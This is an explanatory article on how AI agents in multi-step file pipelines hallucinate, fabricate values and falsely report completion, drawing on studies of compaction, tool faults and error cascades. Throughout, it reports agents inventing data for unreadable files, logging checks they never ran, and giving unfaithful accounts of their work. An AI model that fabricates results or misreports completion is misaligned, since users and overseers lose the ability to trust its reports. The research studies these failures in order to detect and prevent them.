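# Hallucination and false completion in AI agents that run multi-step file pipelines

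## How a file-based agent pipeline works

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software around it carries out the action and returns the result, and the loop continues until the model stops asking for actions. A long job, such as turning a folder of documents into a report, can be split into a file pipeline, which is a series of stages that each read certain files and write others for the next stage. Two particular concerns are that the agent may record things it never observed (hallucination) and that it may report that a job is complete when the files show that it is not (false completion).

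In a hypothetical job, a user has 200 PDF reports, each on the inspection of one site, and wants a written account of how many defects the inspectors found, where and when. Twelve of the PDFs are scans too poor for any of the agent's tools to read, but their file names look like all the others. The pipeline has five stages.

| Stage | Reads | Writes | The twelve scans, in a correct run |
|---|---|---|---|
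| 1. Listing | the folder of PDFs | a file list | 200 rows, scans included |
| 2. Extraction | the file list and the PDFs | an extracted table of site, date and defect count | 12 rows with no values and the note "unreadable" |
| 3. Cleaning | the extracted table | a cleaned table with uniform dates and site names | the same 12 rows, still empty |
| 4. Analysis | the cleaned table | an analysis file of totals and averages | figures from 188 reports, with 12 missing |
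| 5. Writing | the analysis file | the written report | a sentence saying that 12 of the 200 reports were unreadable |

The first four of these products are intermediate files, which one stage writes and a later stage reads. The writing stage never opens a PDF, so it can get information about the twelve scans only from these four files.

### The model, the harness and the tool call

*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a language model as a learned function y = LM(c), where the context c is everything the model receives for one query (usually text, sometimes images) and y is its output. The model cannot open a file by itself. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, opens files and controls what goes into the context, which tools the model may call, where state is stored and when the run stops.

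In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a model plus a harness. They read the source code of eleven harnesses, most of them for programming, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, and divided what they found into seven parts: the loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory and context management, safety permissions, coordination of several agents, and ways for users to extend the system. The parts vary widely in size. Mini-SWE-agent, a research baseline written in roughly 100 lines of Python, gives the model only the command line as a tool, while Claude Code has 43 tools.

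A tool call is model output, in a set format, that names a tool and its inputs. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex handles one. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, the definitions of the available tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request. The model receives the prompt as tokens, which are numbered pieces of text, and produces either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. For a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. Each round of reasoning, action and result is a step, and the ordered record of all the steps in a run is the trajectory. Bolin notes that a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

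So during a run, the model learns about the 200 reports only from tool output. When the agent opens a PDF, the model receives the text that the PDF reader extracted. For one of the twelve scans, that might be an error message, an empty result or a few stray characters, depending on the reader.

### The context window and compaction

Each new query includes the earlier messages and tool outputs, so the prompt grows with every step. The limit is the context window, the most tokens the model can handle in one query, including both input and output. If the inspection reports ran to 5,000 tokens each, the 188 readable ones would total 940,000 tokens, close to the one million that Barbaste and colleagues give as the upper figure for Anthropic's Claude 4 models.

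Most harnesses deal with this by compaction, which replaces the older part of the history with a summary written by a model. Seven of the eleven harnesses in the source-code study do this automatically once the history passes a threshold. Google's Gemini CLI, for example, starts when the history exceeds half of the model's token limit, and keeps the most recent 30% word for word. *Slipstream* (2026) explains that agent systems compact well before the window is full because language models become less accurate as the context grows, even when all the relevant information is still in it.

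Each time an agent's context is summarized, more information can be lost. *You don't need long context* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to remember a series of coin tosses, which will eventually lose results if its summary has a fixed maximum length. It also notes that this loss is avoidable in principle, because a harness can store every message outside the context and give the agent a tool for looking them up. Intermediate files also keep information outside the context. A row that the agent has already written to the extracted table survives compaction, even if the record of reading the PDF does not.

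Compaction can add unsupported entries to an agent's record as well as omit information. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, observe that the summary becomes the agent's only record of the steps it replaces, and also the material for the next summary. Of the 29 compaction instructions they collected from agent systems, 21 call for decisions or next steps as well as a record of events. They then examined 26,881 entries from 667 summaries, which one widely used harness had written while its agent worked on tasks in simulated phone and web applications. Neither the tool outputs nor the previous summary supported 17.9% of the entries. The share was 3.4% among exact identifiers, such as names and numbers, and 67.7% among open to-do items. These figures are upper bounds because the automatic judge that labelled the entries tended to be strict. An unsupported entry is not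 necessarily false, since a plan can be sensible without having a source. But after compaction the model receives plans and observations in the same form, with nothing to tell them apart.

### One stage from start to hand-over

In the extraction stage, the harness loads the file list and the stage's instructions, which name the table's columns and specify what to enter for a report the agent cannot read. The agent calls a tool to open the first PDF, receives the text, picks out the site, date and defect count, and moves on to the next PDF. The harness may compact the history during this process. The agent writes the extracted table with another tool call, and the tool returns a confirmation that the file is on the disk. The confirmation does not show whether the values in the file are right.

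The agent then ends the stage with a message, for example that it has processed all 200 reports and saved the table. The harness or a person then starts the cleaning stage, which takes the extracted table as input and may also receive the closing message.

The stage therefore leaves both the files and the agent's account of them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* draws the same distinction in agent testing between the transcript, which is the complete record of a trial, and the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. An agent that books flights may end its transcript with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

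Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Work Agents*, write this down more formally. A model M and a harness H start from a task T and a workspace in its initial state E₀ (the workspace being the files, applications and records on which the agent works). They produce a trajectory τ, a changed workspace E and an outcome O:

(T, E₀) → (τ, E, O)

Verification is a separate operation V, which yields an assessment S:

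S = V(T, E₀, τ, E, O)

The agent's closing message is at most a small part of the evidence that goes into V. An assessment based only on the message leaves out the workspace, which contains the table.

An ordinary agent loop stops when the model sends a closing message to the user. Bolin notes that every turn ends with such a message, even though a software agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits. Some harness designers add a check at this point, but otherwise the loop ends without any inspection of the files.

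People then rely on the message because it is short. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, note that developers rarely follow each action, and that an agent resuming the work in a fresh context depends on records of what an earlier agent did. They compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the records of the work and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 (37.24%). These included claims that the records contradicted and claims that went further than the records could establish. The rate for document pipelines may well differ. An agent can also report unfinished work accurately or describe successful work wrongly.

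### Pipelines made of folders

*Interpretable Context Methodology* (Van Clief and McDermott, March 2026) describes the most literal version of a file pipeline. A job is a folder, and each stage is a numbered folder inside it. In the paper's main example, which turns an idea into an animated video, the folders are 01_research, 02_script and 03_production. Each contains a plain text contract that specifies which files the agent should read, what it should do with them, and which files it should write. The contract for the script stage lists the research document, a tone guide and a structure guide as inputs, and a draft script as the output. The agent saves the draft in the stage's own output folder, where the next stage finds it. Small local scripts do mechanical work such as fetching data and moving files.

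The design borrows from the Unix tradition of small programs that pass text to one another. One intended benefit is a short context. Van Clief and McDermott estimate that a stage needs 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, whereas a single prompt with all the instructions, reference material and earlier outputs can reach 30,000 to 50,000. Another is that a person can edit and save any output before the next stage runs, and the agent continues from the edited version. In the inspection job, the user could look at the extracted table, find the paper originals of the twelve scans and type in the missing values. Each output folder can also serve as a checkpoint, so a user can rerun one stage without repeating those before it.

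Van Clief and McDermott acknowledge that the evidence for the method is thin. It comes from conversations with an invitation-only community of 52 users. Of the 33 who had worked with pipelines of this kind, 30 said they edited a lot at the first stage, to set the direction, little in the middle, and a lot again at the end, to bring the result back into line with earlier decisions. The other three said they edited about equally throughout. Three members with no programming experience built and ran their own pipelines. None of this was formally measured, the members chose to join, and all the testing used one family of models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. These reports make it plausible that people open and correct intermediate files when the files are easy to reach. Nobody has compared the method with a single prompt on the same tasks, so it is not known whether dividing the work into stages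 makes the output more accurate.

Even when the files are readable, if a phrase in the final output looks wrong, the user has to read them one after another to find which earlier file or instruction it came from. Van Clief and McDermott proposed markers that would link each passage to its source, but had not built them.

*meta-pipe* (Lin and Yeh, 2026) describes a more elaborate pipeline for medical systematic reviews and meta-analyses. A systematic review gathers the studies on a clinical question, and a meta-analysis pools their results statistically. The pipeline's ten stages run from defining the question to writing the manuscript and doing a final quality check. Anthropic's Claude models screen the studies and extract their results, Python scripts handle the data, and the statistical language R does the calculations. Each stage passes a file to the next, such as a bibliography, a table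 of decisions to include or exclude each study, a list of retrieved PDFs, or a table of extracted results.

The extraction stage closely resembles the one in the inspection job. Its instructions tell the model to copy values exactly as the article gives them, to enter "NR" where the article does not report a value, and not to infer or calculate anything. When the pipeline assembles the manuscript, it reads the effect estimates straight from R's output files, a design that Lin and Yeh chose to prevent the model from inventing statistics. People make the decisions at five points, including the scope of the review, disagreements in screening and the rating of the evidence. (The text names interpretation of the findings as the fifth point, while the table of stages puts it at extraction, where a person reviews the items that the software has flagged.)

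Meta-pipe has a written schema for each boundary, which describes the format and fields that the file must have. At the time of publication no program enforced these schemas, though Lin and Yeh planned to add that later. Six of the ten boundaries had some automatic check on the content, such as a search for duplicate records, a test that the listed files exist, or a check that extracted numbers fall within a plausible range. The other four had only documentation, so the agent or a person had to compare the file with its description. Lin and Yeh present the system as an architecture and report no validation data, so their paper shows how someone would build such a pipeline for serious work, but not how often its files are correct.

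### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who study dependable computer systems distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is a wrong state of the system, and a failure is a wrong result that reaches the user. Suppose the booking tool in Anthropic's example returned a confirmation without writing to the database. The defect in the tool would be the fault, the missing reservation would be the error, and the traveller's lack of a seat would be the failure. A fault can exist for a long time without causing an error. An error can also disappear before it causes a failure, for instance when someone corrects an intermediate file between stages.

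An agent hallucination is an action or statement that the agent's instructions, history or observations do not support. MIRAGE-Bench, a set of tests that Yang and colleagues discuss, applies a similar standard to single decisions. It gives an agent a snapshot of all three and checks whether the next action is faithful to them. False completion is a report that the task is done when the files or the environment show that it is not. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this false success and distinguishes it from honest failure, in which the agent admits that it could not do what the user asked.

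The twelve unreadable scans are a difficult part of the input, and by these definitions they are neither an error nor a failure. If the extracted table has values for 188 reports and marks the other twelve "unreadable", and the closing message gives the same count, then the files and the message agree with each other and with the PDFs.

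## How an agent comes to record something untrue

In a faulty run of the inspection job, the extracted table has 200 complete rows. For each of the twelve unreadable scans, the agent has entered a site name in the usual form, a date between those of the neighbouring reports, and a defect count close to the average. None of these values came from a PDF. The table has the right format, the tool confirms that the file is on the disk, and the agent ends the stage by reporting that it has processed all 200 reports.

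*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model's hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. The twelve rows fit that description, but an agent can also hallucinate in its actions, for example by trying to open a file that does not exist. Researchers have classified these mistakes in several ways, and the classifications differ on some cases that matter for work with files.

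### Three classifications

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, judge an action against the information the agent had when it acted. An action is a hallucination if it is unfaithful to any of the following:

- **The task instructions.** The instructions say to copy defect counts exactly, and the agent estimates one.
- **The history of the run.** The agent has already tried to open a scan and received nothing, and later treats the scan as read.
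- **The current observations.** The PDF reader's output contains no date, and the agent enters one.

A single invented row can fail all of these tests at once.

In one case, an agent had to send two colleagues separate messages about their passwords. A click failed, so the screen still showed the conversation with Mike Chen, but the agent acted as if it had opened Mark Johnson's and sent Mark's details to Mike. In another case, a colleague asked the agent a question it had no information about, and it replied "1-2 weeks".

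Zhang and colleagues do not count an action as a hallucination if it is wrong only because the agent does not know the software, its logic is faulty, or its limited context window has lost part of the history.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, start from the end of the run. They count a run as hallucinated if its final answer differs from the reference answer, and leave out runs that ended without a plausible answer. Annotators then looked for the earliest step whose correction would have put the answer right, a task at which the best of 13 models succeeded only 41.1% of the time. From a pilot set of 140 trajectories, the team drew up five categories with 14 sub-categories between them:

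- **Planning:** invented facts, or subgoals that do not fit the task.
- **Retrieval:** poor search queries, incorrect source material, or summaries that misrepresent it.
- **Reasoning:** factual, mathematical, scientific or general mistakes.
- **Tool use:** missing calls, wrong inputs, unnecessary tools, or simultaneous calls that conflict.
- **Human interaction:** incorrect information that came from the user.

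The annotators initially agreed on the category in 81.9% of cases, so the boundaries are not always clear.

*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, a survey by Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), instead classifies hallucinations by the part of the agent's loop they affect: reasoning, execution, perception, memory or communication between agents. It also lists 18 causes. Its definition of execution hallucination, in which an agent claims to have carried out part of the work when it has not, is close to false completion. But both subtypes of execution hallucination concern tools. In one example, an agent looking for attractions in Kyoto calls a travel tool that does not exist. In another, it calls the right tool but adds a language setting that the tool does not have. An agent that claims to have run a check without calling any tool fits the definition but neither subtype.

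All three classifications include mistakes made partway through a run and would cover an invented fact that spoils the result. They differ in what they compare the agent's behaviour with. The table applies each to the inspection job.

| Event | Zhang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent invents a defect count, and the final total is wrong | Hallucination | Hallucination | Hallucination |
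| The agent invents a count that happens to be right | Hallucination, since nothing supported it | Not a hallucination if the final total is right | Hallucination, since the agent made it up |
| The PDF reader returns 7 for a printed 1, and the agent copies the 7 | Not a hallucination, since the agent copied what it received | Hallucination if the total is wrong | Hallucination of perception |
| The user supplies a wrong figure, and the agent uses it | Not a hallucination | Hallucination if the total is wrong | No category clearly fits |
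| The agent adds up the true counts incorrectly | A wrong action with another cause | Hallucination of reasoning | Probably a hallucination of reasoning |

For a file pipeline, the most practical comparison is with the agent's own information. Anyone who has the table and the trajectory can make this comparison for one row without knowing the correct total. It would miss the misread 7, so it does not replace a comparison with the PDF.

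### What unsupported entries look like

The clearest example is an agent entering a value for a file it could not read, as in the twelve rows. An agent can also invent a tool's result. At the end of the cleaning stage, it might log "duplicate check run, 0 duplicates found" when the trajectory contains no such check. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar pattern in conversations, where an agent that had received no reply made one up and continued.

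An agent may also use an invented file path. Example commands often contain a placeholder such as "/path/to/table.csv", and an agent may pass it to a tool as if it were real. A tool that reads files will normally return an error, but one that writes files may create a new file at that location. The agent then receives the usual confirmation, while the next stage goes on reading the old table.

An agent can misinterpret empty output. Suppose it searches the cleaned table for dates in the wrong format, and the command prints nothing. Every date may be correct, but the search pattern may also contain a typo, or the table may have no rows. If the agent records "all dates valid" without ruling out these other explanations, the record may be untrue.

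A summary can also record unfinished work as finished. If the harness compacts the history when the agent has read 150 of the 200 reports, the summary might list extraction as complete and cleaning as the next step. The agent would then start cleaning with 50 reports unread.

### A required value with no source

The extraction instructions require a site, a date and a defect count for every PDF. When the PDF reader returns nothing for a scan, the model still has to produce the next row. Its context may already hold dozens of finished rows, from which it can easily generate a plausible site, date and count. Lin and colleagues attribute this kind of mistake to a lack of "solvability awareness", meaning that the agent does not recognize that it cannot complete the step with the information it has, and may make up the missing inputs. An instruction to enter "NR" for missing values, like the one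 in meta-pipe, gives the model a truthful entry to use, but the model must still detect that the value is missing.

Zhang and colleagues tested a similar situation, where a user asks for something the environment cannot provide, such as filling in a field that does not exist. They gave their snapshots to a range of models from 2024 and early 2025 and had another model judge each model's next action. The models that completed the evaluation hallucinated 41% to 65% of their actions on impossible requests, and 29% to 44% across all the situations tested. The team chose situations that tend to provoke hallucination, so these figures do not measure how often agents hallucinate in ordinary work. The models are also old, and the judge agreed with human annotators on only about 76% of a sample.

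In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 multi-step tasks with real files and databases, and introduced a controlled fault into a tool call. The faults included refused permission, a timeout, a locked database and a result with missing data. Across 2,100 runs, 17.3% ended in a fabricated answer, one that asserted wrong or unsupported values. The rate was 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4, 18.7% for Llama-3.1-70B, 19.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B.

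The fabrication rate varied widely with the type of fault. When the agent received partial data, 38.3% of runs ended in fabrication, compared with 15.3% when the operating system refused access to a file. In 78.1% of the refused-access runs, the agent reported the failure honestly or gave no result. In one of the partial-data runs, a truncated read returned half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up correctly but reported the sum, $32,000, as the total revenue "across all rows", with no evidence that it had seen every row. The true total was $48,750.

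Different faults occur in different tasks, so Kaynar and colleagues also ran an experiment that varied only the content of the faulty result, keeping the tasks and the point of failure the same.

| What the tool returned | Correct answer | Fabricated answer | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial, misleading data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
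| A message that the data was unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

A clear refusal led more agents to the right answer but hardly changed the share of honest failures. The agents presumably looked for the data elsewhere, and every task had an alternative route to it. The folder has no alternative route to the data in the twelve scans. The refused-permission runs may be a closer comparison, because agents recovered the right answer in only 6.6% of them.

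Kaynar and colleagues use the term "silent ingestion" for the mechanism in which an agent accepts faulty data when it first arrives and builds on it. In 554 of the 609 runs where a tool returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once. This suggests that agents don't mainly invent answers after many failed attempts. When a persistent fault was visible and the agent retried the call three or more times, it fabricated an answer in only 7.0% of runs. Reasoning before each action also seems to reduce fabrication. Without it, the fabrication rate rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the share of correct answers stayed almost the same.

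In the inspection job, what the agent records for a scan probably depends heavily on what the PDF reader returns. An error message gives the agent a clear reason to write "unreadable". But if the PDF reader recovers only the heading and two lines of a damaged table, the agent may count two defects and move on.

The experiment is limited because none of its four agents used one of the strongest models of 2026 and its faults were artificial. The type of fault explained more of the variance in fabrication (6.1%) than the choice of model did (3.8%), but most of the variance remained unexplained.

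### Why marking can reward a guess

Even an agent that notices a missing value may have learned to guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that this follows from how developers test language models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

In a review of ten widely used benchmarks, nine used right-or-wrong marking and gave no credit for "I don't know". These included SWE-bench, in which an agent's change to software either passes the tests or fails. The tenth gave partial credit at most.

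Their proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores 0. The expected score for answering becomes

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t because the pt terms cancel. To get the highest score, a model should answer only if its confidence is above the threshold.

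For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.) At 80% confidence, a model's expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 75%, the expected score is 0, the same as for a blank. At 60%, it is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should respond "I don't know".

Suppose a test marks the extracted table this way, and the agent has a one-in-ten chance of guessing each missing defect count correctly. With right-or-wrong marking, twelve guesses have an expected score of 1.2 points, and twelve blanks score 0. With the penalty of 3 for each wrong guess, the twelve guesses have an expected score of 12 × (0.1 − 0.9 × 3) = −31.2.

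Kalai and colleagues note that giving a model a search tool does not remove the incentive to guess. If the search finds nothing useful, right-or-wrong marking still favours a guess, and the same would apply to a PDF reader that returns an empty page. They also argue that some errors arise when a model first learns from a large body of text. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one person's from another's. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they would expect the model to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays after this phase, even if all the text is true. This part of the theory concerns facts that a model learns in training, whereas a pipeline's facts should come from its files. But a site's defect count also follows no pattern, so a model cannot work it out from the other 188 reports.

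The scoring argument identifies the best strategy for a test-taker who knows the marking scheme, but it does not measure how much of an agent's fabrication comes from training on such tests. Agents often reported failure honestly when access was refused, which suggests that models do not always guess. A penalty also works only if the model can detect that it may be wrong, and an agent that mistakes part of a table for the whole has no sign that its total is wrong. Kaynar and colleagues found much the same limit when they added an instruction to report unavailable data and never invent a value. Fabrication fell from about 15% to 6% when permission was refused, but went from 38% to 40% when the data was partial.

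### Information that has left the context

Sometimes the agent did read the relevant information but no longer has it. Suppose it opens a report early in the extraction stage, the harness compacts the history into a summary, and the agent then writes the table. If the summary omits the defect count, the model is in much the same position as with an unreadable scan, except that it can reopen the PDF if it notices the count is missing.

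Instructions can disappear in the same way. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) examines what happens when compaction drops side constraints, the conditions a user attaches to the main task. An agent may then skip a verification step that the user required. In the inspection job, the agent could lose the rule about marking scans "unreadable" unless the harness supplies the stage's instructions again.

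The summary can also change the meaning of what it keeps. In one case from *Slipstream*, an agent had finished editing one program file and was supposed to leave a second file alone. The summary turned this into an instruction to remove a function everywhere, so the agent edited the second file too and broke the program. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) includes a case in which all twelve compacted versions kept the central fact. Whether a run succeeded quickly or exhausted its budget depended on how the summary presented the fact's status, for example as settled or still in doubt.

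All the original runs in *CompAct-Bench* succeeded without compaction. After compaction, the success rate was 68.5% with the best method and 56.7% on average. Some of this drop may be ordinary variation between runs, because the benchmark includes only tasks that the agent had already completed once.

Min and Chen analysed 35 failed runs and found that in 29 of them, the agent caused the failure by acting on an entry in a summary. No earlier output supported 22 of those entries, and 3 contradicted an output. These cases show how a guess in a summary can become an action, but because the analysis covers only failed runs, it does not show that unsupported entries usually cause harm.

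Other results suggest that compaction is often harmless. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) compares five compaction methods on three benchmarks of long tasks, using four leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. No method consistently did better than letting the model write its own summary, even when the harness saved the full earlier context to a file. The lost details may not have mattered much for those tasks, or the agents may not have made good use of the file. Compaction probably does more harm in a job that depends on 200 exact values.

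### The script that never saved its results

*Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026), one user's account of a July 2026 session with Claude Code, shows how a summary can present unsaved work as finished. The agent was running a Python script that sent a series of queries to an online service and was meant to save the answers in a file. The answers to the first two queries, labelled A1 and A2, appeared in the terminal, but a timeout stopped the script before it saved them. The script ended with exit code 143, which indicates that the system had terminated it.

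The harness compacted the session into a summary that listed A1 and A2 as completed, with specific results, but omitted that the script had stopped early. A different version of the model received this summary in a new session and treated both results as confirmed. The user then referred to them in a separate chat, where the model also accepted them. When the user opened the output file, it contained 11 failed queries and no successful ones.

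The values may have been real, since they had appeared in the terminal, but nothing supported the claim that the queries were complete and their results were available for later work. The author describes this as confusing observation with persistence, because the agent had seen the output but nobody had checked that it was on the disk. The table in the inspection job could go wrong in the same way if a script printed the extracted rows and then stopped before saving them.

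This is a single author's report of one main incident. The author does not explain how the output file came to hold 11 failed queries if the script stopped before saving anything. They may have come from another run. The paper gives steps for reproducing the failure, but no results from repeated trials. It also describes three other incidents from the same two days, none with a reported compaction error. In one, a database update had been failing for twenty days, but the model reported that the system was working because no error had appeared in its context.

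## How an error passes from one stage to the next

The faulty extraction stage leaves the twelve invented rows in the extracted table, which the cleaning stage reads next. Their effect on the written report depends on what the three remaining stages do with them. The simplest estimate of how often a long job goes wrong omits this and uses only the number of steps.

### The independent-step model

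Suppose that each step succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened before it, and that a single wrong step ruins the run. A run of n steps then succeeds with probability

pⁿ

With p = 0.99, this comes to 61% for 50 steps, 37% for 100 and 13% for 200 (one step for each inspection report).

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the number of steps H at which the success rate falls to a chosen level s:

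H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If each step succeeds with probability p = 0.99, a run of H = 69 steps has a 50% chance of success. If p rises to 0.999, H rises to 693 steps. An improvement of 0.9 percentage points per step therefore allows a run about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

Sinha and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, because it makes two assumptions that are false for real agents. It assumes that errors are independent, so that a mistake at step 10 does not change the chance of another at step 11, and that nobody repairs an error. But an agent that writes a faulty program can run it, read the error message and fix it.

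Repeating a step can also catch an error before it affects later steps. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a language model working through MD5, a standard algorithm that reduces a file to a short fingerprint, in 196 tool calls that depend on one another. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of completing the run without an error is 0.99^196, or about 14%. To make the arithmetic more reliable, the experiment sampled each basic operation several times and combined the answers. If a model made three independent attempts at every step and took the majority answer, the chance that at least two were wrong would be 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. The whole run would then succeed about 94% of the time.

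But attempts by the same model are rarely that independent. When Sinha and colleagues had a model vote among parallel answers in their own long task, the gain was marginal.

### A chain with two states

A better model uses the probability *a* that a step is wrong after a correct step and the probability *b* that it is wrong after a wrong one. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), Rahman, Kim and colleagues measured *a* and *b* for agents doing software work and for agents doing other tasks in a computer terminal.

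| | Software work | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong after a correct step (a) | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Wrong after a wrong step (b) | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Long-run share of wrong steps | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Mean length of a streak of wrong steps | 1.7 | 2.4 |

The last two rows follow from the first two. Let w be the long-run share of wrong steps. A wrong step can follow either a correct step or a wrong one, so

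w = (1 − w)a + wb

which gives w = a/(1 + a − b). For software work, this is 0.030/0.626, or 4.8%.

Each wrong step is followed by another with probability b, so the mean length of a streak of wrong steps is 1 + b + b² + …, which equals 1/(1 − b). For software work, b is 0.404, so the mean is 1/0.596, or about 1.7 steps. If the same number of errors occurred independently, the mean would be 1.05.

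Because errors cluster, more runs have none. If errors were independent and occurred at 4.8% of steps, 23% of 30-step runs would have no wrong step. In the chain, 40% (0.97³⁰) of the runs that start from a correct state have none. The runs that do have errors have more of them on average than they would if errors were independent.

The measured rates do not prove that one error causes the next. Some tasks are harder than others, so wrong steps would cluster in runs of the harder tasks even if each error had a separate cause.

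### Correct steps on a wrong file

The annotators judged each step on what the agent knew at that point, so a step can be correct even when it uses wrong data from an earlier one. For example, if the analysis agent adds up all 200 rows accurately, that step is correct even though twelve of the rows are invented. In the chain, an agent usually returns to correct steps after about two wrong ones, but the effects of an error can last longer.

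Suppose the extraction stage takes one step for each of 200 reports, the other stages take 40 steps in total, and 12 of the extraction steps are wrong. Then 5% of the 240 steps are wrong, which is close to the long-run share for software work. But every total in the written report includes the rows from those 12 steps.

The condition of the files therefore needs a separate calculation. If every wrong step damaged a file and nobody repaired it, the chance that the files were still sound after n steps would be (1 − a)ⁿ. This is the independent-step formula again, with p = 0.97 for software work. It gives a 22% chance after 50 steps and 5% after 100, while the share of wrong steps stays near 4.8%. These figures exaggerate the damage, since some wrong steps leave the files untouched and agents repair some errors, but they show how results can often be wrong even when few steps are.

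Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, demonstrated the effect with a counting task. Qwen3-8B, a small model, processed a series of records with its reasoning mode off and had to write how many it had seen so far. Without interference, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one of the model's past answers so that the count was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model was still counting from the wrong number 16 to 20 steps later. In another 20 runs, Serval put an exact reminder of the true count before each later message, and every run returned to the right number within two steps. The model could reliably add one, but without the reminder, the corrupted count was the only number it had to add to.

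The same thing happens in data analysis, which more closely resembles the inspection job. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 68 data-analysis tasks, each a series of about 33 requests in which later answers depend on earlier tables and definitions. The paper uses the term "cascade error" for an answer that is correct in itself but fails because an earlier result was wrong. Errors specific to long tasks made up between 52% and 69% of each model's failures. Cascade errors were the largest group of these, and the rest came from forgetting earlier information or using the wrong version of a result.

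The agents' accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenths of a task. Inherited errors probably explain only part of this, since accuracy also fell as requests depended on more earlier results. The agents also took 4.3 fewer steps per request late in a task than at the start. Xu and colleagues suggest that agents come to rely on tables they have already built and check less, which would make early mistakes harder to catch.

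### When a model's own mistakes are in its context

An early mistake can also make new ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, it gets one word, looks up its number, adds that number to a running total and replies with the total.

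All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but the best model in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on each turn also fell as the run continued, possibly because the context was getting longer or because it contained more of the model's own errors.

To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier replies were correct, the smaller models still lost some accuracy, while very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 stayed nearly perfect. As the share of wrong replies rose, accuracy fell further, even in the very large models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. It probably occurs because a language model learns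 to produce a probable continuation of its context, and another wrong answer is more probable after a series of wrong answers.

By contrast, when the Qwen3 models had reasoning switched on and wrote out intermediate work before answering, they were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier replies were all wrong or all right. Their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, which may explain this result. Training that rewards correct results may also make a model less inclined to continue a pattern.

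Reasoning also let models do many more additions in a single reply. DeepSeek-V3 could do no more than six when it had to answer directly. GPT-5 with reasoning could do 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could do 432.

These results do not show that reasoning models repair inherited errors, because the test counts a turn as correct if the change in the total is right, even if the total was already wrong. When asked to recheck their earlier answers, Gemma 3 models improved at first but ran out of context sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking. Removing older turns from the context helped more, but this works only when the latest total is all the model needs.

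The task is artificial, so Sinha and colleagues also looked through annotated failures from three more realistic agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures in these benchmarks resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are rough because whether a step in such tasks is correct is often a matter of opinion.

A file pipeline can give each stage a fresh context, which removes the record of the previous stage's mistakes. That should reduce self-conditioning, but the cleaning agent still receives the twelve rows in its input file.

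### One planted error in pipelines of different lengths

In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted a single error at stage 1 of pipelines with three to seven stages and counted the later stages it corrupted. Each pipeline was a chain of calculations in which each stage used the previous result, so the correct result of every stage was known. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out every stage in all 750 runs.

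There were five kinds of planted faults. A tool error was visible to the agent, and an ambiguous instruction left it to work out what to calculate. The other three were silent: misleading material in the context, conflicting outputs from earlier work, and an action taken too soon.

| Stages in the pipeline | Later stages corrupted by a tool error | By an ambiguous instruction (mean) | By each silent fault |
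|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.2 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 7 | 0 | 3.7 | 5 |

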